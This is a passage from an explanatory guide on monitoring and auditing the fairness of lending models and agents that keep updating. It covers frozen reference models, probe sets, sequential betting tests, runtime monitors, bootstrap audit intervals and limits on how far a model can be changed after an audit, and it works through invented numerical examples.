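true-positive rate = 179 / (179 + 7 × 20) = 56%

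The estimate is rough because it depends on so few people. The estimate would have been 69% if four of the 35 had repaid and 47% if ten had, and differences of that size can easily arise by chance. A lender with few applicants from a group has to make more exploratory loans, combine data from several quarters, or accept that it can detect only large changes.

### Choosing which rates to track

The lender should track the number of applications, the approval rate and, once outcomes are known, both error rates for each group. It also needs to track how often staff overrule the model and how often the system refers a case to a person. Referrals matter because Bilionis and colleagues found that a safety feature withheld predictions more often for poorer households.

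The gap in error rates between groups can be misleading on its own. Ceross and Zhu compared updated models with frozen ones on employment records from the US census, averaging over ten survey years and 29 states. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When the researchers instead weighted each record in the same predictions by the number of people it represented, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points. A monitoring report should therefore give each group's rates and state which population they describe.

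Monitoring that checks one characteristic at a time can also miss disparities between combinations of characteristics. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women in group A, and 40% of men and 60% of women in group B. If the four subgroups are equal in size, the approval rate is 50% for A, B, men and women, even though the rate for men is 20 percentage points lower in B than in A.

Tracking every combination of characteristics is rarely possible. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 10,000 applicants average 250 in each, with far fewer in the smallest. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on past complaints or known disadvantages, and to pool data for the smallest over a longer period. CSIRO also advises watching for new groups of users, who may not have been in the original test.

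### Separating the causes of a change

When a gap widens, the lender needs to know whether its updates, the applicants or both have changed. It can find out with a frozen reference model, which is an unchanged copy of the original system that scores every new application without affecting any decision. The copy has to include the original data processing and approval threshold, because a change in either can alter decisions. Before the first update, the frozen model and the one in use are identical, so the later change in the gap has two parts:

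effect of updating = gap of the updated model on new cases − gap of the frozen model on the same cases

effect of population change = gap of the frozen model on new cases − its gap on the original cases

The comparison is fair only if neither model has trained on the new cases. The lender can ensure this by scoring each application with both models when it arrives, before using it for training. To compare error rates, the lender also needs outcomes for people whom either model would approve, which is another reason to make exploratory loans.

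"Population change" can include effects of the lender's own decisions. If the updated model rejects many people from group B and the better applicants among them go to a competitor, the frozen model will also be scoring a weaker pool. The wider gap would then be counted as population change, even though the lender caused it. To detect this effect, the lender would have to let the original model keep making decisions in some randomly chosen branches and compare the applicants there with those elsewhere, which few lenders would want to do for long.

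#### Probe sets

A probe set is a fixed collection of cases that the lender reruns after every update. Because the cases never change, any change in the results comes from the system. The lender can also run the probes before using a new version on real applicants. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, recommends a fixed test set like this for new versions of medical AI systems.

The probes can be real applications that the lender has kept out of training, or pairs of invented ones that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name. Paired probes need no sensitive data about real people, but they detect only direct reactions to group membership. If an update penalises self-employment, both applications in a pair get the same lower score, even though the update hurts group B more.

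Probe sets become less useful with age. A set from 2024 may contain no delivery drivers even if they make up a tenth of today's applicants. Helsedirektoratet advises updating the set when needed. To keep results comparable over time, the lender should run the old and new sets together on at least one version of the model. Probes can also leak into training, either because someone adds the files to the training data or because engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes. A second set that the engineers cannot see, used perhaps once a year, would show whether good results on the usual probes are still reliable.

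### Four quarters at a lender

The figures in this example are invented. The lender starts with the model from earlier examples, which approves 60% of salaried and 30% of self-employed applicants. Two thirds of group A's applicants are salaried in every quarter, while the salaried share of group B's applicants falls from a third to a fifth. The lender retrains the model before the second, third and fourth quarters. Its probe set consists of first-quarter applications in their original mix.

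| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried share of group B | 33% | 30% | 27% | 20% |
| Model in use: approvals in A and B | 50%, 40% | 50%, 39% | 51%, 33% | 51%, 30% |
| Model in use: gap in points | 10 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| Frozen model: approvals in A and B | 50%, 40% | 50%, 39% | 50%, 38% | 50%, 36% |
| Frozen model: gap in points | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Model in use: gap on the probe set | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

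In the second quarter, the gap grows by one point. The frozen model shows the same increase and the probe result stays constant, so the cause is the change in applicants.

The update before the third quarter produces a model that approves 66% of salaried applicants but only 21% of the self-employed. The gap on the probe set rises from 10 points to 15, and the gap on real applicants reaches 18 points, compared with 12 for the frozen model.

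In the fourth quarter, the gap grows by another three points, although the latest update did not change the probe result. Fewer applicants in group B now have salaried jobs, and the model has penalised self-employment more heavily since the third quarter, so each lost job has a larger effect on approvals.

The gap has widened by 11 points over the year. The change in applicants accounts for 4 of them (14 − 10) and updating the model for the other 7 (21 − 14). The probe set shows that updating would have widened the gap by 5 points even with the original applicants. The other 2 of those 7 points arose because a harsher model was applied to a group with more self-employed people. They can't be assigned to one cause alone, since they required both the update and the change in applicants.

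The lender cannot yet tell from these figures whether the wider gap is justified. A year later, when the loans have matured, it can use the exploratory loans to estimate the true-positive rates for the fourth quarter. The frozen model would have approved 70% of good applicants in both groups. The model in use approved 70% in A but only 56% in B, because it approved 74% of good salaried applicants and 38% of good self-employed ones. The population, which accounted for 4 points of the wider gap, therefore created no gap in true-positive rates, while updating the model created one of 14 points. The lender might still have to justify its use of employment type, but the update is clearly the more urgent problem.

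### Measuring amplification

To see whether a system amplifies a disparity, the lender can divide the gap in its output by the gap in the incoming data:

amplification ratio = gap in approvals / gap in the share who would repay

A ratio above 1 means that approvals differ more between the groups than repayment does. In the example, suppose 80% of salaried and 20% of self-employed applicants would repay throughout the year.

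| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the share who would repay | 20 | 22 | 24 | 28 |
| Gap in approvals | 10 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| Amplification ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The ratio never exceeds 1, so the model does not amplify the incoming disparity in the strict sense. But after the third-quarter update, the model passed on 75% of the disparity instead of 50%. The ratio stayed the same when only the applicants changed, so it is a useful second check on the cause. If the incoming gap is close to zero, the ratio becomes unstable, and it is better to subtract one gap from the other.

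The ratio can also hide a feedback loop that widens both gaps together, as in the earlier example of interest rates. The lender should also compare today's approval gap with the incoming gap from before the loop began. In that example, dividing the fourth-quarter gap of 21 points by the original incoming gap of 20 gives 1.05, up from 0.5. This figure includes changes in the population, so the lender needs both ratios.

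### Setting thresholds and responding

Different checks need different schedules. The lender can run the probe set before every release, calculate approval gaps monthly or quarterly, and add error rates as loans mature. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring*, guidance for UK police forces, recommends regular retesting even when nothing has crossed a threshold, with more testing for riskier tools. It also advises forces to watch for supplier upgrades, which can change a system's performance without any decision by the force. Rao and colleagues say that how often to monitor is still an open question.

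A lender might set these limits in advance:

- It holds back any update that widens the gap on the probe set by more than 2 points from the original.
- It starts a human review if the gap in final decisions is more than 3 points above its original level.
- It stops all updates if the gap in true-positive rates exceeds 5 points.

The size of each limit depends on how much harm a gap does and how much the gap varies by chance. In the four-quarter example, the first limit would have stopped the third-quarter update before it affected anyone. With the previous model still in use, the gap would have been 12 points in the third quarter and 14 in the fourth, when the second limit would have triggered a review.

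The right response depends on what has changed.

| What has widened | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The gap on the probe set | An update | Hold the update or restore the previous version |
| The frozen model's gap on new cases | The population, or the system's effect on it | Have people review affected cases and check error rates |
| The gap in final decisions, but not in the model's recommendations | Staff overrides | Review the overrides |
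| The error-rate gap in both models | A change in who repays | Collect more outcomes, retrain and retest |

Pausing learning stops further drift but leaves the current model in place, so it suits a problem that is still small. Rolling back to an earlier version removes the effect of updates but not of population change. In the fourth quarter, a rollback to the original model would cut the gap from 21 points to 14, not to 10. Retraining takes longer and can create new gaps. The College of Policing includes retraining among the responses to a breached threshold, alongside human review, retesting and a return to the force's ethics committee. Retesting makes sense after retraining as well as before.

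Correcting the model does not help people it has already rejected. If 1,000 members of group B applied in each quarter, the third-quarter model approved 50 fewer of them than the frozen model would have, and the fourth-quarter model approved 60 fewer. Because the lender has kept the inputs, it can identify the rejected applicants whom the frozen model would have approved and reconsider them.

Sometimes an operator has to switch the system off. The College of Policing tells police forces to prepare for this and work out how it would affect other systems. A lender could fall back on an older model or on manual decisions, but manual decisions need staff, and the results of those decisions need monitoring too.

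An alarm has to reach someone who can act on it. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, and *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* calls monitoring useless without a plan for reacting. The College of Policing recommends appointing a product manager to watch for problems and setting up a process for escalating complaints from inside and outside the force. The lender's equivalent of this manager should be able to halt an update without the consent of the team that built it, because that team has an interest in releasing it. The process should also include complaints because they can reveal harms that no chosen metric covers.

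### Monitoring agents

The operator of an agent needs to save a version of the language model, instructions, memory and tools together, since a change in any of them can affect decisions. Rao and colleagues cite research noting that an agent's environment also changes. If a loan agent searches the web for an applicant's employer, the same application can produce a different decision next month because the search results have changed. Recording the results and replaying them during tests removes this difference, unless the updated agent makes a search that the old one never made.

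Probe sets need two adjustments to work for agents. An agent can give different answers to the same request, so the operator should run each file several times and average the results. The operator should also make the agent's memory read-only during the test, as Ma and colleagues did, so that the agent does not store the probes.

Saved versions make it possible to separate the effects of memory and model by swapping them. Suppose an operator runs paired loan files, identical except for the applicant's group, and finds these invented gaps in approvals, in percentage points:

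| | January memory | June memory |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 2 | 8 |
| June model | 3 | 9 |

The gap has grown from 2 points to 9. Changing the memory adds 6 points with either model, while changing the model adds only 1, so the operator should look at what the agent has stored. The operator can make the memory read-only while investigating, attach warnings to prejudiced notes, or restore January's memory. Restoring it also removes any later notes based on a prejudiced one, but erases any useful lessons the agent has learned since January.

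This test requires the January model to still be available in June. Many agents use a language model hosted by another company, which may change or withdraw it. The operator should negotiate advance notice and run its probes on the old and new models while both are available. If the old model becomes unavailable first, the operator can compare the new model only with saved results and cannot test how the old one would have handled new cases.

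Helsedirektoratet advises more extensive monitoring for highly autonomous systems. For a loan agent, this means checking the steps before a decision as well as the decision itself. An agent could approve both groups at the same rate but ask applicants from group B for more documents or take longer to process their files. Only a log of the agent's actions would show this difference.

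## How can a monitor tell a real change in bias from chance?

A disparity gap calculated from one month's decisions is partly luck. Suppose a lender's model would approve 50% of group A and 40% of group B in the long run, and 500 people from each group apply every month. The standard error of the measured gap, which is its typical chance deviation from the true gap, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 500) = 0.031

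or about 3 percentage points. In roughly 19 months out of 20, the measured gap will fall between 4 and 16 points, even though neither the model nor the applicants have changed. A rise from 10 points to 13 is well within this range.

Real monitoring data vary in the same way. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studied models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will repay early. A model retrained every year ranked borrowers better in some months than in others. Simulations in which the link between scores and outcomes never changed reproduced about 70% of this variation between 2016 and 2025 (margin of error 48% to 100%). The study did not compare groups of people, but gaps between groups should fluctuate more than overall accuracy because they are usually measured on fewer cases.

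### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

A significance test with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. A lender that runs such a test on new data every month has twelve chances a year to be wrong:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

With weekly tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. If each month's data is instead added to all the earlier data and the total is tested, the chance rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their cases. It still reaches about 19% after ten tests and keeps growing for as long as the testing continues. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper, notes that ordinary confidence intervals hold only for a sample size chosen in advance. When a lender checks repeatedly and stops at an alarming result, the sample size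 depends on the data.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, which gives each of twelve monthly tests a threshold of 0.42%. But this requires knowing how many tests there will be, and monitoring has no planned end. The lender could instead halve the threshold each time, using 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, which keeps the total below 5% however many tests it runs. By the twelfth test the threshold would be 0.0012%, and only a very large gap would trigger an alarm.

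### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose an anytime-valid test, which keeps its promised false-alarm rate however often someone inspects the results. They imagine a gambler who suspects that a system is unfair and bets on its decisions. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and looks at pairs of decisions, one from each group. Before seeing a pair, the gambler chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. With 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the pair then changes the gambler's wealth as follows:

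new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)]

If the two groups have equal approval rates, the difference in brackets averages zero. The expected multiplier is then 1 whatever the stake, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If the wealth becomes large anyway, either the gambler was very lucky or the approval rates differ.

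The lender raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm risk it accepts. For a risk of 5%, the alarm comes at 20. This threshold follows from Ville's inequality, which has a short proof. Suppose there is no gap, and let *p* be the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. If the gambler stops betting at that point, the average final wealth is at least 20 × *p*, because wealth cannot be negative. This average also cannot exceed the initial wealth of 1, so *p* is at most 1/20. This limit applies to the whole test, so the lender can check after every pair without raising the risk.

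#### How long detection takes

With approval rates of 50% and 40%, there are three kinds of pair:

| Decisions | Chance | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| A approved, B rejected | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 1 + λ |
| A rejected, B approved | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 1 − λ |
| Same decision for both | 50% | 1 |

Because wealth multiplies, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier:

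growth per pair = 0.3 × ln(1 + λ) + 0.2 × ln(1 − λ)

This is largest at λ = 0.2, where it is about 0.0101. Reaching 20 requires total growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 3.0 / 0.0101 ≈ 300 pairs to go off.

A gambler who did not know the approval rates would need more pairs to detect the gap. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, using only the pairs seen so far. By comparison, an ordinary test that looks at the data once needs about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. Being able to look at any time therefore does not require many more people.

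Small gaps take much longer to detect, because the number of pairs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If the approval rates were 50% and 48%, raising the alarm would take about 7,500 pairs even with the best stake.

Most lenders already have some gap and want to know whether it has passed a limit. The gambler can test this by subtracting the limit from each difference. The lender in the four-quarter example starts a review when the gap exceeds 13 points, so the multiplier becomes 1 + λ × (difference − 0.13). After the third-quarter update, the true gap was 18 points, and an alarm would take about 1,150 pairs with the best stake. If only 1,000 members of group B apply each quarter, collecting those pairs would take more than a quarter, so the probe set would give a much earlier warning. To watch for an excessive gap in either direction, the gambler splits the money between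 two bets, and each triggers an alarm when it reaches 40 times its starting amount.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method to repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health-insurance data. Uncorrected tests occasionally detected an unfair model sooner than betting did, but they had very high false-alarm rates. Tests with the halving correction were usually slower than betting.

### Changing models and uneven samples

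The lender can retrain its model during a betting test without losing the test's guarantee. The proof requires only that the expected difference for each pair is zero, given everything that happened before it. The guarantee also holds if the applicants change, as long as the two approval rates stay equal to each other.

The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but it may miss one that closes again, such as a gap caused by a harmful model that the lender used for only a few weeks. An alarm also does not show when the gap opened or whether an update caused it. The lender still needs a frozen reference model to find the cause.

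In one of Chugg and colleagues' experiments, a fair model made the first 400 decisions and an unfair one replaced it. The betting method kept to its false-alarm rate, but the halving correction sometimes did not, because the ordinary test it uses assumes that old and new cases are interchangeable. That assumption fails when the population or the model changes.

Groups rarely apply in equal numbers. If three members of group A apply for every member of group B, a monitor that tests for bias by betting waits for the next applicant from B and averages the decisions for A in the meantime. It can therefore bet only as often as members of the smaller group apply. With five groups, the monitor can run four bets, each comparing two neighbouring groups on a list, and raise the alarm when any bet multiplies its starting money by 80. This requires few bets but can be slow to detect bias. If approval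 rates fall steadily from 50% to 42% along the list, each bet compares groups that differ by only 2 percentage points, although the first and last groups differ by 8.

#### Reweighting a sample

Many operators check for bias using data they collected for another purpose. Suppose half of group B's applicants live in rural areas, but only 10% of the group B files a lender reviews come from there. The lender must then count each rural file 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times and each urban file 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times. Ensign and colleagues used the same reweighting to correct crime records.

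The gambler must also bet less, or a single heavily weighted file could lose more than all the money. Smaller bets make the money grow more slowly. Chugg and colleagues' upper bound on the average detection time rises with the square of the largest weight, so a weight of 5 could multiply the bound by 25. The method works only if the chance of each kind of file entering the sample is known and above zero.

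### How a fair past can delay detection

A long period without bias makes a later change harder to detect, because the gambler usually loses money while there is no bias. With equal approval rates of 50% and a stake of 0.2, wins and losses are equally common. A win and a loss together multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 500 pairs, there will typically have been 125 wins and 125 losses, leaving 0.96¹²⁵, or about 0.006. The average over all possible sequences is still 1, but only because a few very lucky sequences end far above 1.

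If a 10-point gap then opens, the gambler has to recover these losses before reaching 20, and the alarm comes after about 800 pairs instead of 300. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in tests used to decide when a model needs retraining.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the wealth of all the bets:

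new total = (old total + 1) × multiplier

A bet that starts when the gap opens has no earlier losses to recover. But each step adds a new unit of money, so the total will eventually cross any threshold even if there is no gap. The guarantee therefore limits only how often false alarms happen. With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 pairs, or 20 months for a lender with 500 pairs a month.

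The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point gap, with a fixed stake of 0.2 throughout.

| Fair pairs before the gap opens | Single bet, alarm at 20 | Restarted bets, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Under 950 |
| 500 | 800 | Under 950 |
| 5,000 | 5,400 | Under 950 |

The method of Chugg and colleagues lowers the stake when there is little evidence of a gap, so it should lose less during the fair period than the single bet in the table. But their bound on its detection time ignores constant factors, so it does not rule out a delay that grows with the fair period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay can grow in proportion to that period for a related test, which looks for any change in a stream of data. In their simulations, restarting the test made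 detection about 350 times faster for the changes that came latest in the stream.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also warn that an early false alarm can be likely even when the average wait for one is long. For restarted bets, the chance of a false alarm within a given number of pairs is at most that number divided by the threshold. For the lender, that limit is 5% in the first month and 60% in the first year. These limits may be acceptable if an alarm only starts an internal review. If an alarm would lead to a public accusation or a penalty, a lifetime limit is more appropriate. Restarted bets can have one too if their starting amounts add up to no more than 1. According to Shin and colleagues, the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the fair period, which is much slower than proportional growth.

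Xu used both kinds of test on the mortgage models from 2016 to 2025. A single bet that the link between a frozen model's scores and early repayment had fallen below a set tolerance never reached 20. A restarted test for any change in that link raised an alarm in April 2018. The results are consistent because the link had weakened but was still within the tolerance. A lender likewise has to decide whether to test for any change in its gap or only for a gap beyond its limit.

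Restarting also suits systems that change themselves. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) applies it to language-model systems, using bets that an average score has fallen below a set level.

### Runtime monitors

A betting test shows that a gap exists but not how large it is now. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that return a range for the current gap after every case, even while the system's decisions change the population.

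Their main example is a bank whose loans affect credit scores. A borrower who repays gains one point, and one who defaults loses one. In a group of *N* people, each repayment raises the average score by 1/*N*, and each default lowers it by the same amount, except at the ends of the scale. The monitor needs this rule, which the researchers call the change function, but needs no information about how the bank chooses borrowers or how likely they are to repay.

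A plain average of all the scores seen so far would mix old and new conditions. The monitor instead converts each observation to its equivalent at the start, averages the results, and adds back the total change:

current average ≈ mean of (each score − change before it) + total change so far

In a group of ten people, each repayment raises the average score by 0.1. The bank sees applicants with scores of 6, 4 and 5 in turn, and the first two receive loans and repay them before the next applicant is seen. Subtracting the earlier rises in the average from each score gives 6, 3.9 and 4.8, with a mean of 4.9. Adding back the total rise of 0.2 gives an estimate of 5.1 for the group's current average.

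The monitor then puts a margin around the estimate. For scores within fixed limits, it is

margin = √[ (2σ² / t) × ln(2/δ) ]

where *t* is the number of observations from the group, δ is the accepted chance of error, and σ² reflects how widely scores can vary. For scores from 0 to 10, the researchers set σ² to 100. With 10,000 observations in each group and an accepted error of 2.5% per group, the margin is about 0.3 points for each average. The monitor adds the two margins, so it reports the gap to within 0.6 points with at least 95% confidence.

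#### What the range depends on

The estimate's accuracy depends on the change function being right. Suppose the bank's rule implies that a group's average score has risen steadily by 2 points, while the real rise was 1.6. The estimate will then be about 0.2 points too high. More observations narrow the reported range without correcting this error, so the monitor reports a wrong estimate with greater confidence.

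This limits where the method is useful. A credit-scoring scheme may have published rules for how repayments change scores, but no such rule describes how next month's retraining will change a lender's approval rates. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors need at least partial information about changes in the system, and they tested them only in simulations. In those tests, the monitors' ranges always contained the true gap. They also showed that a bank that maximised its returns became fairer over time than one that tried to give qualified applicants from both groups equal chances.

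The 95% confidence applies to each moment separately. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that such a monitor will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever. They also give a wider margin that holds for all times at once. For a single, constant approval rate, their formulas give a margin after 1,000 cases of 4.3 points if it has to hold only at that moment, and 9.4 points if it has to hold throughout. An operator who plans to react whenever the range crosses a limit needs the wider margin.

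### Did updating reduce the gap?

Operators also make claims about the past, such as "a year of updates has made our model fairer". Ceross and Zhu examined how reliably an audit can check such a claim. The audit compares the updated model with a frozen reference model in every period, and the quantity of interest is

D = average over all periods of (|gap of updated model| − |gap of frozen model|)

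The vertical bars mean that the size of each gap counts but not its direction. A negative D means that updating reduced the average gap. Ceross and Zhu apply the formula to true-positive and false-positive rates, but it also works for approval rates. In the four-quarter example, the updated model's gaps were 10, 11, 18 and 21 points and the frozen model's were 10, 11, 12 and 14, so D = (0 + 0 + 6 + 7) / 4 = 3.25 points. This is less than half the 7-point difference in the last quarter. If updating had reduced the gaps in the early quarters, D could be negative even though the updated model's current gap was larger than the frozen model's.

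#### Why small samples distort the answer

Chance makes absolute gaps look too large on average. If groups A and B have the same true rate, one sample might favour A by 3 points and the next might favour B by 3 points. These gaps average zero, but their absolute values average 3. When the true gap is large, samples rarely show a gap in the wrong direction, so the distortion almost disappears.

Comparing two models does not cancel this error unless it affects both equally. In Ceross and Zhu's example, the frozen model has a rate of 50% in both groups, while the updated model has rates of 50% and 55%. Updating has therefore increased the gap by 5 points. With 500 people in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger one, the audit overestimates the frozen model's gap by 1.99 points on average and the updated model's by only 0.04:

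expected estimate = (5 + 0.04) − (0 + 1.99) = 3.05 points

The error is worse in smaller samples.

| People in the smaller and larger group, per period | Average estimate of the 5-point rise |
|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 3.05 |

Averaging more periods does not correct the estimate, because every period has the same error in the same direction. With ten periods instead of one, the estimate varies only about a third as much from audit to audit, but it still centres on 3.05 instead of the true value of 5. In 2,000 simulated ten-period audits of this example, a standard 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 12% of the time. The audits were better at finding the direction of the change, with 58% of the intervals correctly indicating an increase and none indicating a reduction.

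Larger samples within each period reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many people. Getting it down to half a point in this example would take about 8,000 people in the smaller group and 32,000 in the larger one. Keeping the sign of each gap removes this error on average without a larger sample, so the expected estimate would be exactly 5 points. The lender can then report separately whether the gap ever changed direction.

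#### More verdicts and more mistakes

Ceross and Zhu also tested how often audits give the right verdict, using a decision margin of 0.5 points. They classified a result as an increase if the whole confidence interval was above 0.5, a reduction if the whole interval was below −0.5, and a change within the margin if the whole interval was between −0.5 and 0.5. Any other result was inconclusive.

The intervals come from the bootstrap, a method that draws thousands of new samples from the audit data and recalculates D for each. A percentile interval contains the middle 95% of these results. A basic interval is its mirror image around the estimate, with the same width. For example, if the estimate is 2 and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 3, the basic interval runs from 1 to 4. The percentile interval is inconclusive because it includes 0, while the basic interval, calculated from the same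 data, indicates an increase. A third version uses smaller bootstrap samples and rescales the results.

The table covers 2,000 audits of true-positive rates, 100 for each of twenty simulated updating histories, with 1,250 cases in each of ten periods.

| | Percentile | Basic | Basic, smaller samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true value | 92.20% | 84.55% | 78.55% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 | 508 |
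| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 | 64 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 | 1,428 |
| Wrong verdicts as a share of all verdicts | 3.7% | 10.3% | 11.2% |

Switching from percentile to basic intervals produced almost five times as many correct verdicts but fourteen times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the 43 wrong verdicts were false findings of reduced bias. An operator could use such a finding to justify keeping a harmful update.

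No version was best in every setting. In the example with the 5-point rise, basic intervals contained the true value 69% of the time, far more often than percentile intervals. A cautious method that guarantees at least 95% coverage was inconclusive in all 2,000 audits of the same example. These results come from simulated logistic regression models in settings that Ceross and Zhu selected, so the error rates may differ for other models. The results are still a good reason to ask how an auditor calculated an interval and whether anyone has tested that method on similar data.

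A valid 95% interval limits wrong verdicts to 5% of all audits, including the inconclusive ones. If only 10% of audits reach a verdict, up to half of those verdicts could be wrong.

### How many cases are enough?

An auditor needs far fewer applicants if both models score the same ones, because applicants on whom the models agree add no uncertainty about the change. The table shows how many applicants per group an auditor needs to estimate the change in the signed gap to within a given margin with 95% confidence, assuming approval rates near 50% and 40% and models that disagree on 4% of applicants.

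| Margin of error | Different applicants for each model | Same applicants for both models |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 9,400 | 770 |
| ±1 point | 37,600 | 3,100 |
| ±0.5 points | 150,600 | 12,300 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. A lender with 1,000 applicants from group B each quarter could therefore measure a 2-point change in its approval gap, but would need about three years of applications to measure a half-point change.

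Measuring error rates takes more applicants, since only those with the relevant outcome count. Ceross and Zhu's example requires 500 such people in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger one in every period. If 40% of applicants in group B and 60% in group A would repay, a lender checking true-positive rates needs 1,250 applicants from B and about 3,300 from A each period. The lender also needs to know whether each applicant would repay, which means making exploratory loans to those it would otherwise reject.

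### Reaching and reporting a verdict

The lender should fix its decision margin before it sees any results. An interval from 0.3 to 2.1 points indicates an increase if the margin is 0.25 but is inconclusive if the margin is 0.5, so anyone who sets the margin afterwards can pick the result they prefer. The margin should reflect how much harm a wider gap would do, and Ceross and Zhu recommend taking account of the views of the people affected. It also has to be realistic, because a margin of half a point means little if the lender's samples can measure changes only to within 2 points.

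The report should give each group's rates as well as the gap between them, because the gap can shrink without anyone being better off, as it did with the frozen pneumonia model of Davis and colleagues. The report should also state which population and periods the figures cover, how the lender obtained the outcomes, and how it calculated the interval.

"Inconclusive" is a valid audit result. When Ceross and Zhu used percentile intervals, 96% of the audits in their main comparison were inconclusive. They warn against presenting this result as evidence that there is no problem. The interval is still useful. If it runs from −1 to 4 points, the lender can largely rule out a rise of more than 4 points but not one of 3.

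The lender should also decide in advance what to do with an update when the result is inconclusive. If it withdraws updates only after proof of harm, most harmful updates will stay in place when samples are small. Keeping updates only after proof that the gap has not grown beyond the margin is safer for applicants when the old model still works well, but the lender will also withdraw many harmless updates. When the old model is itself getting worse, the lender can release the update to some applicants to collect more data before deciding.

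## How can an outside auditor judge a system that changes during or after the audit?

If a lender retrains its model the day after an audit, the verdict applies to a model that no longer makes decisions. The lender may have had good reasons to retrain, or it may have prepared a fairer model for the audit and replaced it afterwards. The auditor can use sequential tests to keep checking for a gap, but only with continued access to live decisions. Otherwise the auditor has to limit in advance what the lender may change, find out when the system has changed, or state the conditions under which the verdict still holds.

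### Fixing the answers on chosen cases

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied audits in which the auditor can only submit cases and see the decisions. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of a known type, such as any linear scoring rule, provided that it gives the same answers on the audited cases. The models that meet this condition form the "version space". An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if

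|gap of *h* − auditor's estimate| ≤ ε for every model *h* in the version space

A random sample can give an accurate estimate of a model's approval rate and still leave the company free to change that rate after the audit. Suppose a model rejects all 200 members of a group, and an auditor correctly estimates the approval rate at zero after checking the decisions on 100 of them. If the company's models are flexible enough to treat each person separately, it can then approve the other 100, raising the approval rate to 50% without changing any decision the auditor checked.

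An auditor who knows more about the model can choose better questions. If the lender approves everyone at or above a cut-off, and there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, asking about a score in the middle rules out half of them. Ten such questions identify the cut-off. Yan and Zhang's general method picks the question that leaves the fewest further questions in the worst case. It stops when the gaps of the remaining models differ by at most 2ε and reports the midpoint. No deterministic method uses fewer questions in the worst case, but finding the ideal questions takes too much computing time for large classes of models, so Yan and Zhang also designed a faster randomised method that uses somewhat more questions.

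Ajarra and Basu object that the guarantee leaves little room for real updates, because the owner has to preserve the audited answers, and those answers almost determine the whole model. A lender that retrained in good faith would even have to repeat any audited decisions that turned out to be mistakes.

For very flexible models, the auditor also has to ask about a large share of the population. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, a few random questions are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 percentage points, but a manipulation-proof estimate requires asking about more than half of a group.

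#### How far the gap can widen afterwards

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage a company could do after passing an audit of limited size. They assume the worst case, in which the company can change any decision that the auditor did not check. To widen a gap in favour of group A, it would approve A's rejected applicants and reject B's approved ones. If *N* people fall into these two categories and the auditor checks *B* cases, then

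increase in the gap ≥ (*N* − *B*) / size of the larger group

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and approves 500 from A and 400 from B. With 500 rejected applicants in A and 400 approved ones in B, *N* is 900. If the auditor checks 300 cases, the company can still widen the gap by (900 − 300) / 1,000, or 60 points, from 10 points to 70.

That figure is for an auditor who checks only cases the company would want to change. Such a sample would misrepresent the current gap. If the auditor instead needs equal numbers from both groups and a sample gap within 5 points of the true one, a second formula by Verma and colleagues gives a possible increase of about 73 points.

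Real models can't change every decision independently. In experiments on student, credit and criminal-justice data, logistic regression models and neural networks allowed less manipulation than the formulas predict. Larger audits left less room for manipulation but did not eliminate it. Auditing cases near the boundary between approval and rejection worked better than auditing random ones, especially for neural networks.

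The worst case shows that a flexible model can give a few hundred correct answers and still do almost anything elsewhere. It is not a realistic forecast, because a lender that approved almost everyone in A and almost no one in B would soon attract attention.

### Letting the owner update within a declared class

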